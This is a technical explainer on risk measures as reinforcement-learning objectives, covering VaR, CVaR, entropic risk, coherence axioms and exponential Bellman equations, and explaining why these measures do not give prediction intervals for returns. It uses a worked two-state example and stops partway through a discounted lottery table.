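# Risk measures as objectives in reinforcement learning, and why they do not give prediction intervals for returns

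## Returns, policies and what it means to predict a return

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for making decisions in sequence. An agent, such as a robot controller or a program that sets drug doses, repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The usual goal is to choose the behavior that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

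A high average return can include rare disasters. Some researchers therefore replace the average with a risk measure, a rule that turns the probabilities of all possible outcomes into one number. Entropic risk and conditional value-at-risk are common choices, and both give bad outcomes extra weight. Other researchers keep the average and add safety constraints, such as a limit on expected damage. Both approaches produce a number that resembles a forecast of how badly things could go. Whether it is one depends on what "forecast" means, and defining that requires some terms from reinforcement learning and statistics.

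### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible starting state, and a reward for each move from one state to another. Its transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. In most applications the agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience.

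A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies assign one fixed action to each state. More general ones may randomize or use the whole history. A policy of the simple form is enough to maximize the average return, though if episodes have a fixed length, the state must include the time step. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) points out that a risk-averse objective may have no optimal policy of this simple form.

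The return is the sum of the rewards that a policy collects in one episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Z = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀, R₁, … are the successive rewards, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In a maze used in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the only reward is 1, given at the goal, and γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps earns a return of roughly 0.84 to 0.86. In short episodes γ is often 1, so the return is just the sum of the rewards.

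The return Z is random because the environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance. A policy's return distribution from a given start consists of all the returns the policy can produce and their probabilities. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) formally defines it as a function that maps each starting state to the probability distribution of the discounted sum. The mean of the distribution for a given start is the expected return, or value.

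Expected returns obey a convenient recursion, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An algorithm can therefore start at the end of an episode and work backward. Return distributions obey a similar equation, which Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write as

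Z(s) = r(s, A) + γZ(S′),

where A is the action taken in state s, r is the reward and S′ is the next state. The equals sign here means only that the two sides have the same probability distribution. Individual draws from them can differ.

The usual justification for maximizing the average return is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximizing the expected sum of some reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that a person's goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold, but doesn't confirm or refute it outright. Someone who cares about the shape of the return distribution as well as its mean has a reason to look at other objectives.

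### A running example

Hau and colleagues use a small decision process in one of their proofs. It starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action, which gives 0, and a risky action, which gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The episode ends after one step, so discounting has no effect.

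We compare two fixed policies, one for each action in state 1. The risky policy returns −50 with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and 100 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The other half of the time, the coin selects state 2 and the return is 10.

| Return | Probability under the risky policy | Probability under the safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0 |
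| Mean | 25 | 5 |

The mean return with the risky action is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 25. Working backward gives the same answer. The risky action has an expected return of 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40 in state 1, state 2 has an expected return of 10, and the average of the two is 25. An agent that maximizes expected return picks the risky action, since 40 is more than 0.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, call this the risk-neutral paradigm and argue that its main weakness is ignoring every feature of the distribution except the mean. They contrast it with a worst-case paradigm, which considers only the most harmful outcome. In the example, the worst case is −50 for the risky policy and 0 for the safe one, so a worst-case planner chooses the safe policy and gives up 20 points of average return. Risk-averse objectives fall between these two extremes.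 Which policy they favor here depends on the risk measure and how much weight it gives the loss.

### Randomness and ignorance

Suppose now that the chance q that the risky action loses is unknown. The expected return of the risky policy is 55 − 75q, so if the evidence places q between 0.3 and 0.5, the expected return lies between 17.5 and 32.5. Further trials of the risky action narrow that range, and with enough of them it shrinks towards 25. Individual episodes still return −50, 10 or 100, however many trials are run.

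Researchers call the randomness of the episodes aleatoric uncertainty and the ignorance about q epistemic uncertainty. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. Repeated flips improve the estimate of the bias but do not make later flips any less random. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a designer who does not know which arcade game the agent will face has epistemic uncertainty. If the game turns out to be Tetris, the shape of each new piece is a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

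Luis and colleagues distinguish a return distribution, which describes the randomness of episodes in a fixed environment, from the distribution their own method estimates, which is over the expected return. The spread of the latter comes entirely from ignorance about the environment and vanishes as data accumulate. Both are measured in units of return, and their plots are easy to confuse. In the example, the distribution over the expected return shrinks toward 25, a return that no episode produces.

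More data of the same kind does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a construction in which a hidden bit determines the outcome in one region, and all the training data come from another region where the bit has no effect. No amount of that data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the region where the bit matters removes it. The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove is therefore wrong if "more data" means more of the same data. Likewise, in the running example, a million episodes of the safe policy give no information about q, because the safe policy never takes the risky action. Young also finds that when a small share of the data comes from the informative region, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that share.

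*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things, and proposes starting from the decision being made and its loss function. For returns, the simple distinction is enough. Some of the spread would remain even if the agent knew the environment perfectly, and the rest comes from not knowing it.

### Intervals for a mean and intervals for an episode

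Quantiles are the natural way to describe how widely returns spread. An α-quantile is a number with at most a fraction α of returns below it and at least a fraction α at or below it. For the risky policy, the 0.1-quantile is −50 and the median, or 0.5-quantile, is 10. A quantile may not be unique when returns take only a few values. For this policy, every number from −50 to 10 is a 0.2-quantile, and Hau and colleagues follow the convention of taking the largest.

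A prediction interval is a range, computed from data, that is meant to contain one future observation with a stated probability. In reinforcement learning, that observation is the return of one new episode under a given policy. A confidence interval is also computed from data, but it is meant to contain a fixed unknown number, such as the expected return. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces what seems to be the first use of "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Proschan, who wanted a separate name because "confidence interval" generally referred to properties of a population.

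An interval's coverage is the probability that it contains its target, and an interval is calibrated when its coverage equals the stated level. Tian and colleagues call a method that produces such intervals exact. A method is conservative if its coverage is at least the stated level, and asymptotically correct if its coverage only approaches that level as the sample grows.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two intervals can be. The returns of the risky policy have a standard deviation of about 54. Suppose someone runs 10,000 episodes and the sample mean and standard deviation come out at their true values. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

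25 ± 1.96 × 54/√10,000,

or roughly 23.9 to 26.1. This is an excellent estimate of the expected return. As a prediction of the next episode it is wrong every time, since −50, 10 and 100 all lie outside it. With only 25 episodes and the same sample figures, the interval would run from about 3 to 47. It would then include 10, and half of all episodes would land inside. Collecting more data improves the confidence interval and makes it worse as a forecast.

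The range from 10 to 100 does describe single episodes, because it contains an episode's return with probability 0.8. No range has a probability of exactly 0.9, because the return is discrete. The narrowest range with at least 90% coverage runs from −50 to 100 and has 100% coverage.

Dropping the division by √n from the confidence interval, so that it uses the standard deviation of single returns, works well for bell-shaped data but fails for the risky policy. The textbook 80% interval built this way is 25 ± 1.28 × 54, or about −44 to 94. It contains only the return of 10, so its coverage is 50%. A larger sample does not help. WPI warns in a statistics text that the central limit theorem makes confidence intervals for a mean reliable in large samples, even when the population is far from normal, but does not change the distribution of a single future observation.

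Coverage also depends on whether the data are held fixed. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) distinguishes the coverage of an interval given the data used to compute it from the coverage of the method averaged over all possible datasets. Suppose a crude method reports the range from the lowest to the highest return in five episodes of the risky policy. If all three possible returns appear, the range always contains the next return. If all five episodes return 10, the range is a single point and contains the next return half the time. Averaged over datasets, the coverage is about 88%, but someone with one particular dataset can't assume that this figure applies to their range.

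Coverage also depends on the starting state. The range from 10 to 100 has 80% coverage before the coin toss. If the coin lands on state 1, the only possible return inside the range is 100, so coverage is 60%. In state 2 it is 100%. Coverage averaged over all types of patient could badly mislead a hospital that cares about one type.

Researchers who compare learning algorithms face the same choice of interval, but for the performance of separately trained agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of 1,000 agents that learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Their mean return was about −425, but a typical agent got about −450 and some got −250. The paper recommends tolerance intervals to show this variation. A tolerance interval is meant to contain a stated share of the population, such as 90% of agents, with a stated level of confidence. Unlike a confidence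 interval for the mean, it does not shrink to zero width as the number of agents grows.

Experts can confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of single outcomes. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports experiments in which medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty could significantly overestimate a treatment's effect when they saw only the uncertainty of the estimate. Their judgments were more accurate when they also saw the variability of individual outcomes. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) had earlier found that people would pay more for a treatment when they saw 95% confidence intervals than 95% prediction intervals.

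The value of a risk measure is another number that people can mistake for a prediction. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which builds prediction intervals for returns, observes that work on risk-averse and safe reinforcement learning mostly models preferences about risk and generally does not supply such intervals. How a risk objective changes the policy that the agent chooses is a separate question from what we can infer from the objective's value about the return of the next episode.

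## Entropic risk, CVaR and the axioms of coherence

The risky policy in the running example has the higher mean return, but it can lose 50. The same risk measure can favor either the risky policy or the safe one, depending on its setting.

Most of the theory comes from finance. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) treats risk as the capital an investor must add to a position before a supervisor will accept it, so larger numbers mean more risk. With rewards the sign flips, so higher values are better and the agent maximizes them.

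### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the α-quantile of the return, which Hau and colleagues write as

VaR_α(Z) = sup { z : P(Z < z) ≤ α }.

VaR at level α is the highest threshold that the return has at most probability α of falling below. At α = 0.3, VaR is 10 for the risky policy, because only 20% of its returns fall below 10, and 0 for the safe one. An agent that maximizes VaR at this level therefore takes the risky action, and would do so even if the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50. Föllmer and Weber warn that VaR can miss large risks below the threshold.

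Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Other names for it are expected shortfall and average value-at-risk. For the risky policy at α = 0.5, the worst half contains all the losses, with probability 0.2, and enough returns of 10 to make up the other 0.3:

CVaR₀.₅ = [0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10] / 0.5 = −14.

The worst half of the safe policy's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0 and the ranking by mean reverses. The ranking depends on the level α, because CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α goes to 0. Here the two policies tie at α = 7/9, or about 0.78, and above that level the risky policy has the higher CVaR.

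For continuous distributions, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is no higher than VaR. Applying this common description here would wrongly give −7.1, because 70% of the risky policy's returns are 10 or less, so the average would cover 70% of outcomes instead of 50%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers distributions like this one, which are common in practice because many models consist of a finite list of scenarios or samples.

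An earlier paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a technique that finds VaR and optimizes CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

CVaR_α(Z) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[(z − Z)₊] },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why it works, raise z by a small amount. The first term grows by that amount. The shortfall z − Z grows equally in every outcome where the return is below z, so the second term grows by P(Z < z)/α times as much. The slope of the whole expression is therefore

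1 − P(Z < z)/α,

which is positive while less than a fraction α of returns lie below z and negative once more than α do. The maximum is at the α-quantile. At that point, (z − Z)₊ is the gap between the quantile and each worse return. All those worse returns belong to the worst fraction α, and whatever else belongs to it equals the quantile and has no gap. Dividing the expected gap by α gives the average gap within the worst fraction, and subtracting this from the quantile gives the average return there, which is CVaR.

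For the risky policy at α = 0.5, the expression is −20 at z = 0, −14 at z = 10 and −30 at z = 50. The maximum, −14, is the CVaR, and the z that gives it, 10, is the VaR. The formula is useful because it uses an ordinary expectation instead of finding and averaging the worst outcomes. Methods for maximizing the CVaR of a long episode build on it.

### Entropic risk and EVaR

Entropic risk uses the whole distribution and weights bad outcomes exponentially:

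ρ_β(Z) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)], with β > 0.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) derives entropic risk from the utility function u(t) = (1 − e^(−βt))/β. When β is positive, each additional unit of return is worth less than the one before, and losses hurt increasingly as they grow. Entropic risk is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent would value as much as the gamble. A negative β describes an agent that seeks risk, but *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) notes that researchers do not agree on the sign convention, so the same β can mean opposite attitudes in two papers.

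At β = 0.01, the expectation for the risky policy is

0.2e^0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.1) + 0.3e^(−1) ≈ 0.893,

and −100 × log 0.893 is about 11.4. The safe policy scores 4.9, so the agent takes the risky action. At β = 0.02 the scores are 0.3 and 4.8, and the agent switches to the safe one. The switch happens at a β of about 0.0156. As β approaches 0, entropic risk approaches the mean, and as β grows without limit it approaches the worst case.

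For small β, a series expansion gives a simpler expression:

ρ_β(Z) ≈ E[Z] − (β/2) Var(Z).

The approximation is exact when returns follow a normal distribution. The risky policy has a variance of 2,925, so at β = 0.01 the approximation gives 10.4 instead of 11.4. At β = 0.02 it gives −4.3 instead of 0.3, a much larger error. The variance counts the gain of 100 as a deviation from the mean, just like the loss of 50, whereas the exponential gives the loss far more weight.

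CVaR, entropic risk and the mean-variance criterion all belong to one family, the optimized certainty equivalents, which Mortensen and Talebi (2026) study in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. Each has the form

max over η of { η + E[u(Z − η)] }

for some utility function u. Föllmer and Weber interpret η as the part of an uncertain income that someone takes now as a fixed sum, leaving the remainder uncertain. The exponential utility above gives entropic risk. A utility that is 0 for gains and multiplies losses by 1/α gives CVaR, and the formula is then the one from Rockafellar and Uryasev. With u(t) = t − (β/2)t², the result is the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

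Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, connects entropic risk to quantiles. For any β > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(Z ≤ z) ≤ e^(βz) E[exp(−βZ)].

Choose z so that the right-hand side equals α. The return is then no higher than z with probability at most α, so z cannot exceed the α-quantile. Solving for z gives ρ_β(Z) − (1/β) log(1/α), which is entropic risk minus a correction for the level. Every β yields a lower bound on the quantile, and EVaR is the highest of these bounds:

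EVaR_α(Z) = sup over β > 0 of { ρ_β(Z) − (1/β) log(1/α) }.

For the risky policy at α = 0.5, the best β is about 0.03 and EVaR is about −31.4. The bound is very loose here, since the 0.5-quantile is 10.

| Measure | Risky policy | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 5 |
| VaR, α = 0.3 | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | −14 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 11.4 | 4.9 |
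| Entropic risk, β = 0.02 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| EVaR, α = 0.5 | −31.4 | 0 |

### The four axioms

With so many candidates, it helps to ask which properties a risk measure should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called any measure that has all of them coherent. For rewards they are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A return that is at least as high in every outcome is at least as good | If Z ≤ Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) |
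| Translation invariance | A guaranteed bonus raises the value by exactly the bonus | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c |
| Positive homogeneity | Scaling all returns scales the value | ρ(λZ) = λρ(Z) for λ ≥ 0 |
| Diversification | Combining two positions is never worse than valuing them separately | ρ(Z + Z′) ≥ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) |

VaR satisfies the first three axioms but not the fourth. For example, suppose two independent assets each lose 100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise return 0. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 0 because its chance of a loss is below the level. Holding both gives a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so the VaR of the pair is −100. Splitting the same money equally between the two assets gives a VaR of −50, so an investor who maximizes VaR would put everything into one asset. CVaR does not have this problem, since it is −80 for each asset, which sums to −160, but −103.2 for the pair.

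Föllmer and Weber point out that VaR does not penalize diversification when returns are jointly normal and α is at most 0.5. It can do so when losses are rare and large, and such losses are often the reason for using a risk measure.

Entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. Doubling every return has the same effect on the ranking as doubling β, since ρ_β(2Z) = 2ρ_{2β}(Z). At β = 0.01, the risky policy is worth 11.4, but doubling its returns lowers its value to about 0.6. The safe policy with doubled returns is worth 9.5, so an agent that preferred the risky policy now prefers the safe one. Because β is measured in inverse units of reward, a designer who rescales the rewards must also rescale β to keep the same ranking. CVaR is positively homogeneous, so rescaling the rewards does not change its rankings.

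Whether this is a defect is a matter of opinion. Under positive homogeneity, a gamble that is acceptable at one size is acceptable at a million times that size, which Föllmer and Weber consider questionable in finance. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures. These drop homogeneity and apply the diversification rule to mixtures:

ρ(λZ + (1 − λ)Z′) ≥ λρ(Z) + (1 − λ)ρ(Z′), for λ between 0 and 1.

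The word "convex" comes from the cost convention; for rewards, the function is concave. If a measure is homogeneous, the rules for sums and mixtures are equivalent. Entropic risk satisfies the rule for mixtures but not the one for sums. For example, two identical copies of the risky policy, which always win or lose together, have less than twice the value of one copy. For independent returns, the entropic risk of the sum equals the sum of the entropic risks.

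Among certainty equivalents that come from a continuous, increasing utility function, only the mean and entropic risk are translation invariant. Föllmer and Weber attribute this classical result to Bruno de Finetti.

The mean-variance criterion fails monotonicity, the least controversial axiom. A free lottery ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal probability has mean 50 and variance 2,500, so with β = 0.1 it scores 50 − (0.1/2) × 2,500 = −75. The criterion therefore ranks the ticket below having no ticket, which scores 0, even though the ticket can never lose anything. This happens because the quadratic utility starts to fall once gains exceed 1/β.

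### Risk as a worst case over reweighted probabilities

Coherent measures have a second description, the dual form, under mild continuity conditions. Suppose the returns z₁, z₂, … have probabilities p₁, p₂, …. Replace these with other probabilities ξ₁, ξ₂, … from a permitted set U, and take the lowest expected return that results:

ρ(Z) = min over ξ in U of Σ ξᵢzᵢ.

Different coherent measures correspond to different sets. For CVaR, U contains every ξ with ξᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α, so no outcome can become more than 1/α times as likely as it is under p. At α = 0.5, the probability of the −50 return can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.4. The worst ξ in U gives that return probability 0.4 and the return of 10 the remaining 0.6, so the expected return is 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 10 = −14, as before.

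For EVaR, the limit applies to the distribution as a whole. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(ξ‖p) = Σ ξᵢ log(ξᵢ/pᵢ)

measures how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, and U contains every ξ whose divergence is at most log(1/α). At α = 0.5, the worst choice gives the loss a probability of about 0.71.

The dual forms also show how the three quantile-related measures compare. If no ratio ξᵢ/pᵢ exceeds 1/α, then the average logarithm of these ratios cannot exceed log(1/α). Every reweighting that CVaR permits is therefore also available to EVaR, which takes its minimum over a larger set. Since CVaR averages returns no higher than the quantile, the full order is

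EVaR_α ≤ CVaR_α ≤ VaR_α.

In the example these are −31.4, −14 and 10.

Entropic risk is not coherent, so it has no such set. Instead, every reweighting is available at a price:

ρ_β(Z) = min over ξ of { Σ ξᵢzᵢ + (1/β) KL(ξ‖p) }.

The minimizing probabilities are proportional to pᵢ exp(−βzᵢ). At β = 0.01, they raise the chance of the loss from 0.2 to 0.37 and cut the chance of the return of 100 from 0.3 to 0.12. The expected return falls to −1.0, and adding the penalty of 12.4 gives 11.4. A larger β gives the penalty less weight, and at β = 0.02 the chance of the loss rises to 0.55.

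Föllmer and Weber describe the reweighted probabilities as plausible models, taken more or less seriously according to the penalty. In these formulas, however, α or β sets how far the probabilities can move, regardless of how much data supports them. Whether the dual form also covers ignorance of the true model is therefore a separate question.

### Spectral and law-invariant measures

CVaR gives equal weight to everything in the worst fraction α and no weight to anything else. Spectral risk measures allow a smoother choice. They are weighted averages of all the quantiles,

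ρ(Z) = ∫₀¹ σ(u) q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile and the weights σ(u) integrate to 1. Such a measure is coherent if the weights never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. CVaR has a weight of 1/α up to level α and 0 beyond it. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on the worse ones, which violates the condition.

The spectral measure that Föllmer and Weber list as MINVAR is especially easy to interpret because it is the expected value of the lowest return in n independent episodes. For n = 2, the risky policy produces at least one loss with probability 0.36 and two returns of 100 with probability 0.09. The lower of its two returns averages −3.5, compared with 2.5 for the safe policy. So even with n = 2, MINVAR favours the safe policy, although the risky policy has the higher mean.

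All the measures so far are law-invariant, meaning they depend only on the probabilities of the returns, not on which events produce them. Mixing CVaRs at different levels gives the coherent spectral measures. By the Kusuoka representation theorem, every law-invariant coherent measure is the lowest value over some set of these spectral measures, provided any event of positive probability can be split into two events of positive probability.

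The representation implies that if one policy's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every level α, then every law-invariant convex measure, including entropic risk, ranks it at least as high. In the running example, the safe policy has the higher CVaR below α = 7/9 and the risky policy has the higher CVaR above it, so reasonable measures can disagree about which policy is better.

### The dispute over outliers

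Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that moving a fraction ε of a return distribution to a disastrous value −K can lower any law-invariant coherent measure by an arbitrary amount, however small ε is. Like the Kusuoka representation, the general theorem assumes a probability space without atoms (indivisible lumps of probability).

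The proof is short. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, each choice of z gives an expression that is linear in the probabilities. CVaR is the maximum of these, so the CVaR of a mixture of two distributions cannot exceed the corresponding average of their CVaRs. A certain return of −K has a CVaR of −K. Writing P for the original distribution, we get

ρ(contaminated P) ≤ (1 − ε)ρ(P) − εK,

and the right-hand side falls without limit as K grows. Averaging CVaRs preserves the inequality, which extends it to coherent spectral measures. Taking the lowest value over a set of these preserves it too, and by the Kusuoka representation that covers every law-invariant coherent measure.

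If the risky policy also has a 0.1% chance of returning −100,000, and its other probabilities are scaled down to match, its CVaR at α = 0.5 falls from −14 to −214, while its VaR stays at 10. Its entropic risk at β = 0.01 falls much further, from 11.4 to about −99,300. Entropic risk isn't coherent, but it satisfies the same inequality.

CVaR is sensitive to extreme losses but much less to extreme gains. If the outlier is a gain of a million instead, CVaR at α = 0.5 hardly changes, whereas the mean rises by about 1,000. VaR is also less stable than the example suggests. At α = 0.2 the risky policy has a VaR of 10, because exactly 20% of its returns are lower. The 0.1% contamination raises that share just above 20%, and VaR drops to −50. As long as ε is below α, the outlier cannot pull VaR down to −100,000, but it can make VaR jump across a gap between possible returns.

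Statisticians usually count sensitivity to outliers as a fault, because one corrupted record can ruin an estimate. Shapiro and Li take the result as a reason to study measures that are not convex, but acknowledge that some authors see the sensitivity of CVaR as an advantage. Rockafellar and Uryasev credit CVaR with quantifying "dangers beyond VaR", and Föllmer and Weber write that convex measures are meant to be sensitive to the tail. VaR gives the better answer if the −100,000 is a typing error. But if it is a real crash that happens once in a thousand episodes, a measure that stays at 10 leaves out the most important fact about the policy.

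Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small change. The contamination argument measures a change by the amount of probability that moves, here 0.1%. The Wasserstein metric instead multiplies that probability by the distance it moves. By that standard the change is about 100 units of return, and CVaR at level α can move by at most 1/α times as much, or 200 in this case. Föllmer and Weber report that Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle used metrics of this kind to build an index of robustness from 0 to 1 for convex measures, on which CVaR gets the maximum score.

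These comparisons all hold the distribution fixed while varying the measure, but an agent chooses its policy to suit the measure. In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018) study positions optimized under a slightly wrong model, comparing each position's risk under that model with its risk under the true one. In many simple problems, a small model error can make the true risk of a position optimized for VaR much higher than the model predicts, while positions optimized for CVaR are generally robust. This reverses the ranking in an earlier paper by Cont and colleagues, which found VaR more robust when both measures are applied to the same position.

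The running example shows how this can happen. At α = 0.2, an agent that maximizes VaR takes the risky action because its VaR is 10, compared with 0 for the safe action. If the true chance that the risky action loses is 0.401 instead of 0.4, losses make up 20.05% of returns and the actual VaR is −50. An agent that maximizes CVaR at the same level takes the safe action, whose value is 0 under either model. Losses with a total probability of up to α do not lower the VaR agent's objective, so whenever extra risk brings extra gains, the agent has a reason to raise the probability of loss all the way to α.

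## Maximizing entropic risk over many steps

In the running example the agent makes a single choice, so it can compare two policies directly. Over many steps there are too many policies to compare one by one. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there are 3²⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state at every step. An algorithm needs a recursion like the Bellman equation for the mean, and *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) gives one for entropic risk.

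### The exponential Bellman equation

Suppose that episodes have H steps and no discounting, and write Z_h for the sum of the rewards from step h onward. Maximizing the entropic risk of Z_h is the same as minimizing E[exp(−βZ_h)]. The exponential turns the sum of rewards into a product:

exp(−βZ_h) = exp(−βr(s, a)) × exp(−βZ_{h+1}).

By the tower property of expectation, averaging within each possible next state and then across next states gives the overall average. Therefore

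E[exp(−βZ_h) | s, a] = exp(−βr(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) E[exp(−βZ_{h+1}) | s′].

None of the weights on the right is negative, so lowering the expectation in one next state can never raise the total. The agent can therefore find the best action in each next state separately, whatever happened before. If W_h(s) is the smallest achievable expectation from state s, then

W_h(s) = min over a of { exp(−βr(s, a)) Σ p(s′ | s, a) W_{h+1}(s′) },

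starting from W = 1 after the last step. This is the exponential Bellman equation. Taking logarithms and dividing by −β puts it in units of return:

V_h(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + ρ_β(V_{h+1}(S′)) }.

The Bellman equation for entropic risk differs from the ordinary one only in using the entropic risk of the next value instead of its expectation, so solving it takes about as much computation.

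In the running example at β = 0.01, the risky action in state 1 is worth 12.8 and the safe action is worth 0. State 2 is worth 10. The entropic risk of a coin toss between 12.8 and 10 is 11.4, the same value as from the full return distribution. At β = 0.02, the risky action is worth −7.8, so the agent chooses the safe action.

### Why this works only for exponential utilities

Dynamic programming works backward and keeps, in each state, the action whose remaining return scores best on the chosen measure. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that if this procedure maximizes a measure of the return in every undiscounted problem of fixed length, the measure must have two properties, independence and translation.

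Independence means that if one return distribution scores higher than another, mixing both with the same third distribution does not reverse the order. CVaR lacks this property. At α = 0.7, an agent already in state 1 of the running example prefers the risky action, which has a CVaR of 14.3 compared with the safe action's 0. Before the coin toss, however, the safe policy has the higher CVaR, 2.9 compared with −7.1, even though the toss only mixes in the same certain return of 10. An algorithm that works backward would choose the risky action in state 1 and end up with the worse policy.

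Entropic risk has the translation property, so adding a constant to every return does not change how it ranks actions. A utility function that counts negative returns four times over lacks this property. In state 1, the risky action has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 100 = −20, so the agent takes the safe action, which returns 0. If the agent has already collected 50, the possible totals are 0 and 150 for the risky action and 50 for the safe one. The risky action is then better, with an expected utility of 90 rather than 50. Under this utility function, the best action depends on past rewards, which the state does not record.

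These properties leave very few candidates. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a continuous measure with the independence property ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility function u. Two utility functions produce the same rankings only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so translation requires

u(z + c) = a(c)u(z) + b(c), with a(c) > 0.

If u is smooth, differentiating gives u′(z + c) = a(c)u′(z). Only constants and exponentials solve this equation for u′, so u is linear or exponential. Marthe and colleagues conclude that exponential utilities, with the mean as a limiting case, are the only continuous measures that ordinary dynamic programming can optimize exactly. De Finetti showed that the same two kinds of utility are the only ones with translation-invariant certainty equivalents.

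Distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the return distribution of every state, does not enlarge the set, because the theorem holds even for an idealized algorithm that stores these distributions exactly. Quantiles do not meet the theorem's continuity condition, but the procedure still fails for them because they violate independence.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can compute a policy's variance by carrying the mean and second moment backward together, but it can't find the policy with the best trade-off between mean and variance this way. The theorem still allows dynamic programming when the state includes the reward collected so far. Methods for CVaR add this reward to the state, which makes the problem larger.

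### What discounting changes

With discounting, the return is r + γZ′, where Z′ is the return from the next step onward. Its entropic risk is

ρ_β(r + γZ′) = r − (1/β) log E[exp(−βγZ′)]

= r + γ × { −(1/(βγ)) log E[exp(−βγZ′)] }

= r + γρ_{βγ}(Z′).

The risk parameter changes from β to βγ after one step and is βγᵗ after t steps, so the agent becomes less and less risk-averse. At γ = 0.95, the parameter halves in about 14 steps and falls by 99% in 90.

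Discounting affects the agent's risk tolerance because entropic risk is not positively homogeneous. It shrinks later gambles, and the agent is more tolerant of small gambles than of large ones. In Marthe and colleagues' terms, with discounting the ranking of gambles would have to stay the same under multiplication by γ as well as the addition of a constant, and exponential utilities do not meet that condition.

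The Bellman equation therefore links the values at one risk parameter to the values at a smaller one:

V_β(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γρ_{βγ}(V_{βγ}(S′)) }.

The best action in a state can differ from step to step. Researchers have responded by accepting a policy that changes over time, by holding the risk parameter fixed, or by dropping the discount.

### Letting the policy change over time

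*Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner, 2026) illustrates the effect with a lottery held every two steps, with a prize of 7. The player can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, pay nothing for a 50% chance, or receive 1 and take a 20% chance. The discount factor is 0.95 and β starts at 1. The table gives each option's contribution to the total value.

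| Lottery | Current β | Pay 1, 80% chance | Free, 50% chance | Receive 1, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| 3rd | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
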